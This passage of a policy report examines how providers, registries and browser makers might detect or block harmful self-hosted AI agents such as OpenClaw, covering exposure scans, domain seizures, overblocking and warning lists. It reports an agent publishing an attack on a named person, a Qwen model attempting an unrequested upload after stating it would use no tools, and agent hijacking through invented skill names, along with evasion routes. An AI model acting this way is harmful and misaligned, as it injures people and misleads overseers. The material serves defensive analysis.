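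Neither study measured how often its method mistakes ordinary household traffic for an agent, which is what a provider would most need to know. Pouryousef and colleagues had their classifier choose from a fixed list of models or tasks, and the unfamiliar traffic in AgentPrint's harder test came from other agents. Neither study tried to separate harmful agents from harmless ones. An agent that researches and publishes a fair blog post would produce much the same traffic as MJ Rathbun did when it attacked Scott Shambaugh.

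The methods also reveal a good deal about people who have done nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues guessed which of 12 occupational groups a person belonged to from the set of agents that person preferred. Among 49 real participants, the correct group was in the top three guesses 69.1% of the time, compared with about 25% for three random guesses.

### What scans from outside can find

A scanning company such as Censys tries to connect to addresses across the public internet and records the responses. Operators manage an OpenClaw agent in a browser, through a control page with a distinctive title. On 31 January 2026, Censys found 21,639 exposed copies of OpenClaw by searching for the titles "Moltbot Control" and "clawdbot Control". Less than a week earlier, it had seen about 1,000.

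Such a scan misses ordinary home installations, which don't accept outside connections. It also misses agents whose operators reach them remotely through an encrypted tunnel, as OpenClaw's documentation recommends.

Other counts of OpenClaw copies exposed online are far higher. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reports that the security company SecurityScorecard found 28,663 addresses with exposed control pages. SecurityScorecard's first search, by page title, found 24,034 copies, and a later search by browser-tab icon found 40,214. *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) reports that its count had passed 135,000 by 12 February. AI Insight Log's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* describes a public list with 250,586 entries. Claw Times repeats an interview in which Etay Maor of the security company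 Cato Networks searched Censys data live and got a count of almost half a million.

Some of this is real growth, since the number of exposed agents was rising daily, but the searches also counted different things. Censys's January search left out the newest title, "OpenClaw Control", which made up 8.8% of the copies in *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures*. Only 47.3% of the copies there used OpenClaw's default port, so a search limited to that port would miss about half. Searching by icon finds more copies, but only 23,505 of the 40,214 that SecurityScorecard found this way showed an active control page.

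The largest figures are the least convincing. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Censys counted 85,478 exposed control pages on 7 April. Maor's search of the same company's data returned several times as many results, so it probably matched many things other than working control pages.

The latest figure, from a Censys report using data up to July 2026, is more than 54,000, over a third below the April count. Sabin (2026) covered the report in October in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*. Counts from one company are easier to compare, but they also change with its methods. In a preview of the same report, Censys (2026) estimated that about 183,000 addresses had exposed AI tools of all kinds in October 2025, but the final report gave 164,088.

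An earlier report that exposure had fallen by about 53% was probably premature. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026), from the security blog CyberDesserts, compared the 63,070 live copies in Censys data on 31 March with SecurityScorecard's count of 135,000. But the two companies used different methods, the 31 March search covered only four ports, and Censys's own count was higher a week later. The post rightly adds that when an operator closes the port, the agent disappears from the count but keeps all its permissions.

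Most agents that scans find are on rented servers. The 2,500-address sample in *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* included 880 at DigitalOcean and 660 at Alibaba. In the March data, roughly half of the exposed agents were on the networks of three Chinese companies, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Rented servers may be overrepresented partly because container images accept outside connections by default. That could also explain why Techzine describes OpenClaw as open to the internet by default and Censys describes it as local.

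Nobody knows how many agents are running unseen in homes. Judging by the OpenClaw Foundation's figure of 4.5 million new agents a week, scans probably find only a small fraction of agents, even if that figure greatly overstates actual use. An exposed control page is a reason to warn the owner, not evidence of harm, but a scanning company usually can't identify the owner. Pogorelec describes the same problem with industrial equipment on consumer and mobile networks, where public records name the carrier rather than the equipment's operator.

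Scans are more useful when the software itself is a reason for suspicion. Shadowserver's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) reported about 4,200 exposed copies of AI attack frameworks on 23 November. On most days, around 70% were copies of ARTEX, which several threat groups have used, according to Lake's *ARTEX* (2026). Some copies belong to security teams testing their own systems, so an installed copy does not prove bad intent. But over two weeks in November, more than 80 addresses running such frameworks also sent traffic to Shadowserver's honeypots. That combination gives a provider or hosting firm much better grounds to act than an exposed OpenClaw page does.

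### Why an accurate detector could still flag mostly innocent customers

Suppose a provider has 10 million customers, 1,000 of whom run harmful agents. Its detector catches 95% of those agents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other customers. These numbers are invented, and nobody has demonstrated a detector this good on household traffic.

The detector would find 0.95 × 1,000 = 950 harmful agents. It would also flag 0.001 × 9,999,000 = 9,999 other customers. The share of flagged customers who really have a harmful agent is therefore

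950 / (950 + 9,999) ≈ 8.7%.

The share is low because only one customer in 10,000 has a harmful agent, so even a tiny error rate among the rest produces far more false alarms than correct ones. The table shows the effect of changing the detector or the group it checks. The detector catches 95% of harmful agents in every row.

| Situation | Customers checked | Harmful agents among them | Others wrongly flagged | Harmful agents found | False alarms | Flagged customers who are real cases |
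|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 950 | 9,999 | 8.7% |
| Less precise detector | 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 950 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| Much more precise signal | 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.0001% | 950 | 10 | 99% |
| Only customers already reported | 20,000 | 200 | 0.1% | 190 | 20 | 91% |

A signal like Mirai's sequence number would give even better results than the third row, but the fourth row is more realistic for agents. There, the provider checks only customers whom outsiders have reported, and one in 100 of them has a harmful agent instead of one in 10,000. Nine out of ten alarms are correct, but the provider misses the 800 harmful agents that nobody reported.

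Running the original detector every day would produce more false alarms. If its errors were independent from day to day, it would flag about 3% of innocent customers, or nearly 300,000 people, at least once in 30 days. In practice, it would probably keep flagging the same households, such as those of programmers whose coding agents work overnight.

An alarm with a 9% chance of being right might justify a closer look, but it is a poor reason to move a customer into a walled garden, because the provider would restrict more than ten innocent households for every harmful agent it caught.

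Internet providers can more easily act against an agent when the harm it does is visible in its network traffic. An agent that probes thousands of addresses for weaknesses or joins a flood attack produces traffic that few households have any reason to send, unlike one that harasses someone through a GitHub account. The provider can act on this traffic without knowing whether AI was involved.

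## Blocking and seizing domain names

An internet provider that can't tell a harmful agent from a harmless one can still cut both off from a particular website. This is usually done by interfering with the site's domain name, because agents, like browsers, normally look up a name before they connect. The method has worked well against botnets when many infected computers depended on a few names that nobody else needed. But self-hosted agents mostly depend on names that millions of other people also use, so blocking those names would affect those people too.

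### How a lookup works and who can interrupt it

Suppose an agent tries to fetch a file from downloads.example.com. Its computer sends the name to a resolver, which in most homes belongs to the internet provider. If the resolver has no recent answer stored, it works through the name from right to left. A root server directs it to the registry for .com, the company that keeps the master list of names with that ending. The registry's servers direct it to the servers responsible for example.com, which return the numeric address. The resolver passes the address on and stores it, typically for a few minutes to a day.

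The company that runs the resolver can return a false answer or none, either to protect its users or because a court or regulator has ordered it to. The block can cover a single subdomain, such as downloads.example.com, and leave the rest of example.com alone, but it affects only people who use that resolver.

A suspension reaches much further because, once stored DNS answers expire, the name stops working worldwide, along with every site and email address under it. Either the registry or the registrar, the company that sold example.com to its owner, can suspend the name. They usually act on their own, under their terms of service, after a complaint, but a court can also order a suspension.

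Defenders fighting a botnet often prefer to redirect a domain name to a sinkhole, so that they can also identify the infected computers. For this they need either a court order or the cooperation of the registrar or registry. If nobody has registered the name yet, they can register it themselves.

### The Conficker Working Group

Defenders used this last method on a very large scale against the Windows worm Conficker. The fullest account is The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security. It relies mainly on interviews with 15 members of the working group, who also reviewed the draft, so its conclusions largely reflect the working group's own view.

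Computers infected with the Conficker worm looked for instructions at domain names that changed daily, rather than on a fixed command server. Every computer used the same formula to generate 250 meaningless names each day, and tried them every three hours. The worm's author could work out a future day's list, register one of the names and leave new instructions there. Researchers soon extracted the formula from the worm and could generate the same lists. By registering a name themselves, they could keep the author from using it, but they could not take over the botnet, because the worm used encryption to reject other people's instructions.

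The security company FireEye had tried this in 2008 against the spam botnet Srizbi. It registered the names for about two weeks, but then the cost became too high and the criminals regained control. Conficker's opponents avoided that problem by bringing in the companies that run the registries. The first version of the worm used five top-level domains (endings such as .com), which three companies managed. The second version, from late December 2008, used eight. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the domain name system, agreed for the first time to waive its registration fees, and China's registry agreed to block the .cn names. When Microsoft announced the group on 12 February 2009, its members had already registered every name for the next ten days.

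The author responded with a version that generated 50,000 names a day under more than a hundred top-level domains, most of them belonging to individual countries. The group had less than three weeks to prepare before infected computers began using the new list on 1 April. Most country registries cooperated, but some wanted a court order before blocking a name that someone already owned, and a few said their national rules did not allow the request.

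As Asghari and colleagues point out, the attackers needed only one of the day's names, while the defenders had to block them all. If the defenders overlook each name with probability p, independently of the others, their chance of blocking all n names on a given day is

(1 − p)^n.

If defenders failed to block one name in 10,000, a rate invented for this example, they would block every name on a list of 250 on 97.5% of days, but every name on a list of 50,000 on fewer than 1% of days. But the longer list had a drawback for the malware's author, because each infected computer tried only 500 of the 50,000 names a day. A single registered name would have reached about 1% of the infected computers in a day, and the author would have needed about 70 names to reach half of them.

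In March 2009 the group missed two or three names (The Rendon Group gives both figures), mostly through human error, and the botnet's author used them to upgrade part of the botnet. Nearly a million computers got the new version. On 1 April the group blocked every name and nothing happened. But the new version let infected computers pass updates directly to each other, and a week later the author used this to install a spam program and fake antivirus software. According to Asghari and colleagues, close to a million people bought the fake antivirus, at $50 to $100 each. Police in several countries arrested people connected with the scheme in 2011.

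Members considered their greatest success to be keeping the botnet's author from taking control of it, and their greatest failure to be not cleaning the infected computers. The success is harder to judge, because the author never seemed to try very hard and members admitted that a determined author would have found a gap.

Wrongful shutdowns were rare, and the group reversed them quickly. It also had to deal with generated names that happened to belong to someone. One name on the list for 13 March belonged to Southwest Airlines, which redirected it to a sinkhole. Otherwise, millions of infected computers might have overwhelmed the airline's website. Volunteers did much of this work on nights and weekends, with no agreed end date. Several members described burnout, and some country registries eventually stopped blocking names for the newer version.

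### How well later takedowns worked

*Beheading Hydras* (Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues, 2013) examined three takedowns that Microsoft carried out through American courts. It used lookup records from a large North American internet provider to check whether infected computers could still find their controllers.

Lookups of the seized names stopped after the 2011 takedown of Kelihos, a spam botnet. But its computers could also contact each other directly, and new versions soon appeared. In the 2012 action against a Zeus botnet, Microsoft redirected names that were not in the court order and took some from another organization's sinkhole. A third takedown gave Microsoft control of 3322.org, a domain with a very large number of separate sites under it. Related names with known links to malware still received almost 14 times as many lookups as the names Microsoft redirected, so most of the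 suspicious traffic continued.

Nadji and colleagues also estimated what a wider seizure would have caught in the Zeus case. Seizing every name that had recently shared a server with the known ones would have covered 98% of the names they judged likely to be malicious, but only about 3% of the names seized would have been in that category. Their method of identifying malicious names was rough, but 3% is so low that sharing a server is clearly poor evidence that a name is malicious.

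They were more optimistic about the next takedowns, judging that defenders could probably disable 42 of 45 botnets active in April 2013 through domain names alone. By their classification, 25 of these had no fallback and 17 had a fixed list of spare names, which defenders could also seize. The other three generated new names or connected infected computers directly to each other. Conficker was therefore unusually hard to stop compared with many botnets that received less attention.

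Bribery can undo a technically sound seizure. The controllers of Mariposa, a botnet of about 600,000 computers, got their domain names back by bribing a registrar. The courts in the Microsoft cases sealed their orders, which made outside scrutiny difficult. Nadji and colleagues proposed independent arbitrators, like those who settle trademark disputes over domain names, as a faster and cheaper alternative to the courts with some oversight.

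### ICANN's duties on abusive names

Since 5 April 2024, ICANN's contracts have required registrars and registries to act promptly when they have good evidence that someone is using a domain name for phishing, malware, botnets or a few related kinds of abuse. The requirement covers general endings such as .com and .org, but not those that belong to countries and territories. The ending .ai belongs to the territory of Anguilla, so the requirement does not cover openclaw.ai or a fake download site with the same ending.

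In the first six months, ICANN opened 192 investigations and resolved 154 of them, which led to the suspension of more than 2,700 names. By April 2026, according to NiceNIC's *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement*, it had opened nearly 530 investigations, and more than 25,000 abusive names had been dealt with. That total is about half the number of names Conficker generated in one day, but it excludes names that registrars suspend without pressure from ICANN.

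ICANN can also withdraw a registrar's accreditation, as it did with the Estonian company behind Trustname.com, effective 11 September 2026. According to CADE Project's *ICANN terminates two registrars over compliance and DNS abuse failures*, the company had received four formal breach notices and repeatedly failed to deal properly with reports of phishing and other abuse. Until recently, enforcement depended on complaints and scheduled audits. ICANN's *Proactive DNS Abuse Mitigation Enforcement Framework* (2026) describes a plan to look for negligent companies that neither method would catch.

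These duties would help against a .com site that distributes a malicious copy of OpenClaw, but they would not help someone in Scott Shambaugh's position, because ICANN's definition of domain name system abuse does not cover insulting articles.

### Protective resolvers

Some resolvers block malicious names as a service. Quad9, a Swiss non-profit, checks each lookup against lists of malicious domains from security companies and replies to a match as if the name did not exist. DNS4EU, which the European Union helped to fund, opened to the public in 2025 and offers both filtered and unfiltered versions. Some governments run similar services for public bodies. Users or their employers generally choose these resolvers, and anyone who meets a mistaken block can switch to another.

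The number of lookups a service blocks is a poor measure of how well it protects people. A single computer infected with the first version of Conficker could have produced 2,000 blocked lookups a day by trying 250 names eight times each. A better test would measure what share of malicious names the service misses and how many lawful ones it blocks.

The main weakness of blocklists is that they miss newly registered domains, because they are based largely on past reports. Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting* (2026) describes criminals who put malicious pages online within hours of registering a name. Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which sells a service meant to fill this gap, but the weakness follows from how the lists work.

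### Encrypted lookups and direct addresses

Traditional lookups are unencrypted, so an internet provider can read and alter them even when a customer uses someone else's resolver. Newer methods encrypt them. With DNS over HTTPS, for example, a program sends its lookups to a resolver of its choice over an ordinary encrypted web connection. The provider can't see which name the customer looked up, and a block on its own resolver has no effect. The chosen resolver can still filter names, and encryption doesn't restore a name that a registry has suspended.

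A program that already has a server's numeric address can skip the lookup, which gets around both a resolver block and a suspension. But the program loses contact if the server moves and nobody gives it the new address. An agent that can run commands could also change its computer's resolver or find another address for the same file. It might do this just because its first attempt failed, not to evade a block.

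An authority that wants its blocks to reach these users has two main options. It can order independent resolvers and VPN companies to block the names too, or it can order internet providers to block numeric addresses. Italy and Spain have tried both options against illegal football broadcasts.

### Overblocking in Italy and Spain

Italy's blocking system, Piracy Shield, started in February 2024. Copyright holders submit domain names and IP addresses to an online platform, and internet providers must block them within 30 minutes. Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues explain in *90th Minute* that neither the providers nor the regulator, AGCOM, check a request before the block takes effect. At launch, the system had no procedure for removing a block.

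In the first month, a copyright holder submitted an IP address belonging to Cloudflare for blocking, and more than 40,000 websites that used it became unreachable from Italy. On 19 October 2024, another copyright holder submitted drive.usercontent.google.com, which Google Drive and YouTube depend on. Providers lifted the block after several hours, but some users still had trouble the next day because resolvers had stored the false answer. The same month, Italy added an appeal procedure and extended the blocking duty to resolvers and VPN companies anywhere in the world. Sommese and colleagues knew of only one resolver, Google's, that had begun to comply.

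AGCOM does not publish its list, so the researchers used a leaked copy and checked it against public lookup tools. By June 2025 the list contained 10,918 IP addresses and about 42,700 domain names. Almost 99% of the addresses were still blocked. Hosting companies often rent the same address to one customer after another, so a new customer can inherit a block meant for a previous one.

APNIC's *An Italian case study* (2025) found 7,114 other domain names that the blocks had made wholly or partly unreachable, and confirmed that 510 of them had nothing to do with streaming. Blocks on names alone accounted for only about 300 of the 7,114 and 2 of the 510. Blocks on addresses caused nearly all the rest. Blocking a name is therefore usually much more precise than blocking an address, though one badly chosen name can still do a lot of damage, as the Google Drive incident showed.

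Spain blocks IP addresses during football matches. A Barcelona court authorized the blocks in December 2024 at the request of LALIGA, the football league, and they began in February 2025. The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), a non-profit that measures internet censorship, studied their effects in *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain*. It combined volunteers' connection tests from January to June 2026 with lookups of 9.2 million popular domains, and found that 554,507 of these domains were wholly or partly affected at some point. They included the sites of the Australian Senate and several branches of Amnesty International.

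During many matches, blocking 4 to 20 addresses for an hour affected more than 400,000 domains. Cloudflare hosted about 90% of the domains affected over the whole period, and one address at the website company Squarespace accounted for 18,592. The total is approximate because OONI began its lookups only in May and used them to estimate the effect of earlier blocks. Spanish providers lifted most blocks soon after the match ended, but a block against an agent would have no such natural end.

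### Do agents contact invented addresses?

The best-documented cases of AI models trying to reach invented addresses involve addresses under a real domain. In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere published a trace of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an Alibaba model that anyone can download. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* describes how the model, during a security test, tried to upload a file to a storage location in Beijing that nobody had mentioned. The model had just written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. The upload failed because the test environment had no internet access.

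InsiderLLM's *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out* (2026) collects similar reports from people who run Qwen models at home. One user counted 16 attempts in one session to fetch invented Alibaba storage addresses instead of the page the user had named. Another logged 367 attempts with a modified copy of the model. In a third case, with an unidentified model, the agent fetched 11 such addresses, one of which contained a fragment of the file it was working on.

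Cohere saw the behavior in fewer than one call in 100,000 and could not tell whether it was deliberate. Researchers quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) thought it was more likely a leftover from training. The addresses look like logs from an internal Alibaba tool, which supports that explanation. Cohere sells competing models, but it published the trace and a script so others could check.

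The invented addresses are under aliyuncs.com, a domain that Alibaba Cloud's customers share, so suspending it would cut off all of them. A resolver could block only the storage location that keeps appearing in the logs, and operators can do the same on their own machines.

Models also invent entire domains. Unit 42 gave two small commercial models 685,339 prompts about 913 well-known brands and collected 2.1 million web addresses. These included 13,229 malicious ones and about 250,000 domains that nobody had registered. Unit 42 identified some names 18 to 51 days before criminals registered them. The study did not measure whether agents visit the addresses that models write.

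Defenders could register such names in advance, as they did with Conficker's. Registering all 250,000 would cost $2.5 million a year at $10 a name. But Conficker's formula gave defenders the complete list for each day, while prompting a model gives them only a sample of the names it might generate. Other models and differently worded prompts would produce more.

There is better evidence that agents act on unregistered names they find on websites. Schneier's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* describes an experiment with 8,265 documentation files that websites publish for AI systems. Researchers found that 120 of the files named software packages or domains that nobody had registered. They registered a few and published harmless packages that would contact their server. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company contacted the server, and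 a few dozen more followed. Here the mistake was in the websites' own files, so correcting them would help more than blocking names.

### Which names matter to a self-hosted agent

| Name to block | Effect on self-hosted agents | Who else would lose access |
|---|---|---|
| A fake OpenClaw download site | Prevents new downloads; installed copies keep running | Almost nobody, unless it is part of a legitimate site |
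| A command server for hijacked agents | Cuts off the attacker; agents keep working for their operators | Almost nobody, if the server has its own domain |
| ClawHub | Prevents installation of all its skills, good and bad; installed skills remain | Honest publishers, and users of other agents that install skills from it |
| A model company's interface | Stops agents that rely on that company alone | Every business and program that uses the same interface |
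| openclaw.ai | Removes the recommended installer; npm, GitHub and container copies remain | People looking for documentation or security advice |

A fake download site is the easiest domain to justify blocking or seizing, because its only purpose is to deceive and both a protective resolver and a registrar can act against it without affecting OpenClaw. Blocking openclaw.ai would inconvenience newcomers but would not stop agents that are already installed. It could also make those agents less safe if their operators missed a warning about a security flaw.

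Blocking a model company's interface would stop many agents, but it would also stop customer-service systems, translation tools and everything else built on the same model. MJ Rathbun's operator was already switching between several providers, so blocking one might have had little effect. The agent's blog was on GitHub, where sites normally have names ending in github.io. A resolver could block that one blog, but suspending github.io would take down every other site there too.

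Hijacked agents are the closest match to a botnet. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers could make OpenClaw run their commands by registering skill names that models tend to invent. An attacker who used this to install ordinary remote-control software would need a way to send it commands. If the software relied on its own domain, defenders could redirect the domain to a sinkhole and find the affected machines. An attacker could avoid this by sending the commands through Telegram or GitHub, because registries are unlikely to suspend those services' domains to stop one botnet.

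## Browser warning lists and download checks

A browser maker can keep people away from a malicious site by showing a warning before the page opens, even if the site's domain name still works. Google runs the most widely used list of malicious sites, Safe Browsing, and Chrome, Firefox and Safari all check addresses against it. Microsoft Edge uses Microsoft's own service, SmartScreen. These four browsers account for about 93% of browser use. A warning is milder than a domain suspension because the user can override it. It also depends on a person seeing it, and a person may not see it when an agent is doing the browsing.

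### How Safe Browsing checks an address

According to Google's *Safe Browsing FAQs*, the company scans its web index every day for sites that may be infected and opens them on a virtual machine to see whether it becomes infected. It uses statistical models to detect phishing sites. A new entry takes half an hour on average to appear publicly.

Google's *Local List Mode* describes how a browser then uses the list. If someone opens downloads.example.com/agent/setup.html, the browser prepares six versions of the address, because Google might have listed that page, its folder or the whole domain. The versions are the full path, the folder and the bare site, each under both downloads.example.com and example.com.

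The browser runs each version through SHA-256, a function that turns any text into a 256-bit number called a hash. It looks for the first four bytes of each hash, called a prefix, in a list stored on the device. If it finds no match, the page opens and Google learns nothing about the visit. If it finds one, it sends that prefix to Google's server, which returns every full hash on its list that starts with the prefix. The browser shows a warning only if one of these matches a full hash it computed. If the request fails, the browser treats the address as safe.

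Four bytes can take 2^32 values. If the stored list holds one million different prefixes, the probability that a random address matches one by chance is

1,000,000 / 4,294,967,296 ≈ 1 / 4,295.

With six versions to check, the probability rises to about 1 in 716. Someone who opened 100 unrelated addresses of this kind every day would trigger an unnecessary request about once a week but wouldn't notice, because the full hash would not match. A chance match of all 256 bits is practically impossible, so when a browser warns about a harmless site, it is almost always because Google added an entry it should not have or made one too broad.

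A stored list of threats can be out of date. Under the previous version of the protocol, devices typically received the latest entries after a delay of 20 to 50 minutes, according to Google's *Migration From V4*. As of 2021, 60% of attack sites lasted less than 10 minutes. In version 5, the current one, the device stores a list of sites that are probably harmless, and the browser queries the server immediately about any other site. If the server does not respond, the browser uses the stored list of threats.

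Chrome has checked sites in real time by default since March 2024. To protect privacy, it encrypts the prefixes and sends them through a relay run by another company, Fastly (Google, 2024). Fastly sees the user's IP address but cannot read the prefixes, which it passes to Google without the address. Users can opt in to Enhanced protection, which shares more data with Google and tries to recognize dangerous sites not yet on the list.

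### Reputation checks on downloads

SmartScreen also checks downloaded programs. *Best Practices for SmartScreen AppRep* (2024), a post on text/plain, a Microsoft engineer's personal blog, describes the process. When a user runs a downloaded program, Windows sends Microsoft the file's hash and details of any certificate the developer signed it with. If Microsoft knows the file is safe, the program starts normally. If Microsoft knows it is malicious, a red dialog blocks it. If the file is unknown, Windows shows a dialog asking the user to confirm, and it does much the same when it can't reach the service.

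Rare software is classed as unknown even when nothing is wrong with it. Changing a single bit of a file changes its hash, so every new version of an unsigned program starts with no reputation. Microsoft gives no exact threshold for building one up, but mentions several weeks and hundreds of clean installations. A hobbyist who releases an unsigned build every month and gets 50 downloads of each would never reach that number. Signing with a certificate lets reputation carry over between versions, but a new certificate also has to build up a reputation.

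### How much the warnings prevent

Most people who see a warning turn back. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined more than 25 million Firefox and Chrome warnings of all kinds. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Malkin and Egelman, 2018) noted that better designs had since persuaded more people to comply. Current figures are hard to find. Google last updated its public charts of warnings in September 2023 and has since archived them.

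A warning helps only if the site is on the list, and the latest measurement suggests that most new scam sites are not. Kaur, Horáček and colleagues (2026), in *ReDence*, ran an AI system that investigated websites on newly certified domains from 1 to 28 October 2026. They confirmed 4,042 scam sites by hand. As soon as the system found a site, they began visiting it in automated copies of Edge and of Chrome with Enhanced protection turned on, and they continued for a week.

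| Type of scam site | Sites | Safe Browsing, at first | Safe Browsing, within a week | SmartScreen, at first | SmartScreen, within a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 types | 4,042 | 16.3% | 33.0% | 15.2% | 31.3% |
| Bank or card company impersonation | 374 | 44.1% | 69.8% | 42.0% | 70.6% |
| Tech support | 161 | 34.2% | 58.4% | 37.9% | 55.9% |
| Investment | 473 | 13.3% | 29.0% | 13.3% | 31.3% |
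| Online purchase | 793 | 12.5% | 26.7% | 11.2% | 24.8% |
| Home improvement | 83 | 4.8% | 12.0% | 7.2% | 15.7% |

Both services did much better against sites that steal passwords. Safe Browsing initially caught 44.1% of these and 7.9% of the rest. The later figures probably overstate how well both services did, because the researchers reported every site to both companies when they found it. Google confirmed that the reports had helped it identify 83 of the sites. None of the 17 categories covers sites that simply distribute malware, so the results are only a rough guide to how either service would treat a fake download page for an agent.

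Most of this gap exists because Google and Microsoft haven't yet recognized dangerous sites, which faster list updates can't fix. Google attributed only 25–30% of missed phishing protection to out-of-date lists, and Kaur and colleagues found low coverage even with real-time checks.

Malicious pages on well-known hosting services may be even less likely to be listed. *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024) tracked PDF files that lure people to harmful sites. Over 17 months, Safe Browsing listed 0.4% of the PDFs' addresses, and almost none of those it listed were on reputable, well-known domains. This may be because a broad entry for a shared domain would put a warning on thousands of innocent pages. In March 2013, Google flagged a significant number of hosting providers when only some of their subdomains carried malware, and took a day to correct the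 mistake.

Google describes its false positives as "very few" but gives no rate. The service examines billions of addresses a day, so even a tiny rate would mean many wrong decisions.

### Immich and the cost to hobbyists

Immich is free software for storing photos on one's own server instead of with a company like Google. In October 2025, the project's developers found that browsers were showing a red warning page on every site under immich.cloud, the domain they used for testing and internal tools. A few users complained that their own installations had been flagged too. Visitors could still reach the sites by opening the details and clicking a small link, but Rasmussen (2025), in *Google flags Immich sites as dangerous*, expected very few to do so.

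The developers waited a few days for the warning to go away, then learned that they had to appeal through Google Search Console, a service for website owners that requires a Google account. There, Google accused the sites of trying to trick people into installing unwanted software or revealing personal information. The listed addresses all led to temporary copies of Immich that the developers had created to test proposed changes. The developers replied that both the product and the copies were theirs, and Google removed the warning in a day or two.

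The Immich team's appeal succeeded, but the warning returned as soon as they created another test copy. Rasmussen guessed that Google finds the new addresses on GitHub, where Immich posts them automatically, and mistakes the pages for imitations of Immich. Google doesn't appear to have confirmed this. The team decided to move the test copies to a separate domain so that the next warning would do less damage.

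The explanation is plausible because self-hosted software, like a phishing campaign, puts the same logo and login form on hundreds of unrelated domains. Rasmussen mentions that many other popular projects have had similar trouble. An OpenClaw control page on an operator's own domain has the same features, so it could easily be flagged too. The warning would hinder the operator's access to the page while the agent behind it kept running.

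Developers tend to wait longer for SmartScreen warnings to clear. Microsoft offers no way to request a reputation review for consumer computers and advises developers to let downloads accumulate. A small German publisher of research software, it audiotranskription (2026), wrote on Microsoft's support forum in April that its installers had triggered warnings for over four months after it renewed its certificate, although no antivirus program flagged them. The company had submitted its installer through a Microsoft security portal three days earlier and was still waiting. Participants in a developers' forum thread, *Microsoft SmartScreen and OV Certificates*, reported that warnings still appeared after seven weeks and, in one case, stopped only after seven months.

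A developer can also lose their reputation without doing anything. In *Trusted Signing*, Gregory N (2026) reported that his company's programs began triggering warnings around 1 April, when Microsoft's signing service switched to a different intermediate certificate. These complaints come from people who had a problem, so they don't indicate how common it is. They do show that the burden falls mainly on small publishers, since a program with a million users would quickly regain its reputation.

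### Stopping a person from installing a harmful agent

In February 2026, OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills use external websites to hide in plain sight* described a polished website that offered an "official" command-line tool for OpenClaw. The site, hosted on a shared domain of the web company Vercel, told visitors to paste a command into their terminal. The command contained a disguised instruction to download and run malware.

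A Safe Browsing warning could have stopped people from reaching that page. Once they had copied the command, SmartScreen was unlikely to help. Windows usually checks a program's reputation only if the file is marked as coming from the internet. This mark comes mainly from browsers and some email and messaging programs, so a file downloaded by a terminal command normally lacks it. OpenClaw's genuine installer also uses a pasted command, so operators have no reason to find the method suspicious.

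Malicious skills use similar methods. VPNCentral's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills* reports that the security company Koi Security found skills whose instructions told users to download a ZIP file, sometimes with a password, or to run a script from a text-sharing site. The script again bypasses the browser's check. The browser can check the ZIP file if the user downloads it there, although a password makes the contents harder to scan.

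Warnings could also protect people who already run an agent. An operator who hadn't installed the January 2026 fix for OpenClaw's one-click flaw would have been safer if the browser had blocked a malicious page. But somebody would have had to detect or report the page first, and the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* mentioned no confirmed widespread attacks.

There seem to be no public reports of Google listing openclaw.ai or ClawHub itself as dangerous. Imitation sites are harder to check because Google's public lookup shows only whether it currently considers a site dangerous. It does not show whether, or how soon, Google listed a fake site that has since disappeared.

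Google has no obvious reason to list the real sites. It names three main kinds of dangerous page on its lists: social engineering, malware and unwanted software. The blog post in which MJ Rathbun attacked Scott Shambaugh was none of these. Listing openclaw.ai because some agents misbehave would require reading those categories very broadly.

### Do agents' own browsers check the lists?

Command-line download tools such as curl don't use Safe Browsing or SmartScreen, so an agent that fetches a page or file this way gets no warning, even if the address has been on Google's list for weeks. Automated browsers may use these services, depending on how they are set up.

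By default, OpenClaw gives the agent a separate profile in Chrome, Edge, Brave or another browser based on the same code, and controls the browser partly through Playwright, a browser automation tool. OpenClaw's built-in address rules mainly keep the agent from accessing the operator's private network and aren't designed to recognize malicious sites.

Playwright and the similar tool Puppeteer normally start Chrome with a setting that turns off background network services, including Safe Browsing. Developers use these tools mainly to test websites, where unrelated traffic is a nuisance. It is unclear whether OpenClaw's separate browser uses the same setting. In a single old report, *Enable Chrome safebrowsing error with puppeteer*, the developer orirab could not get Google's test page to produce a warning even after removing Puppeteer's default settings.

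There is much better evidence that automated browsers can use the lists when configured to. Kaur and colleagues controlled Chrome through Playwright, turned on Enhanced protection and recorded warnings on hundreds of sites. Automation therefore doesn't prevent the check, but an operator can't assume that the check is happening.

An operator's own browser protection settings may not carry over to the agent either. Hermes Agent, a self-hosted agent from Nous Research, normally installs its own copy of Chromium and starts each session with a fresh profile, so it would not pick up the protection level the operator chose in their everyday browser. OpenClaw can instead attach to the Chrome the operator already uses. That browser should keep its usual protection, but it also holds the operator's logins, so a hijacked agent could use the operator's accounts.

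Developers of agent software have mostly chosen other safeguards. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026), a study of scams aimed at web agents, compared several frameworks and listed no safeguard that checked sites against a list of known malicious ones. Browser Use could restrict the agent to certain domains, while Agent-E and SeeAct relied on instructions telling the model to ask or stop when a step looked dangerous. The study listed no safeguard for Skyvern.

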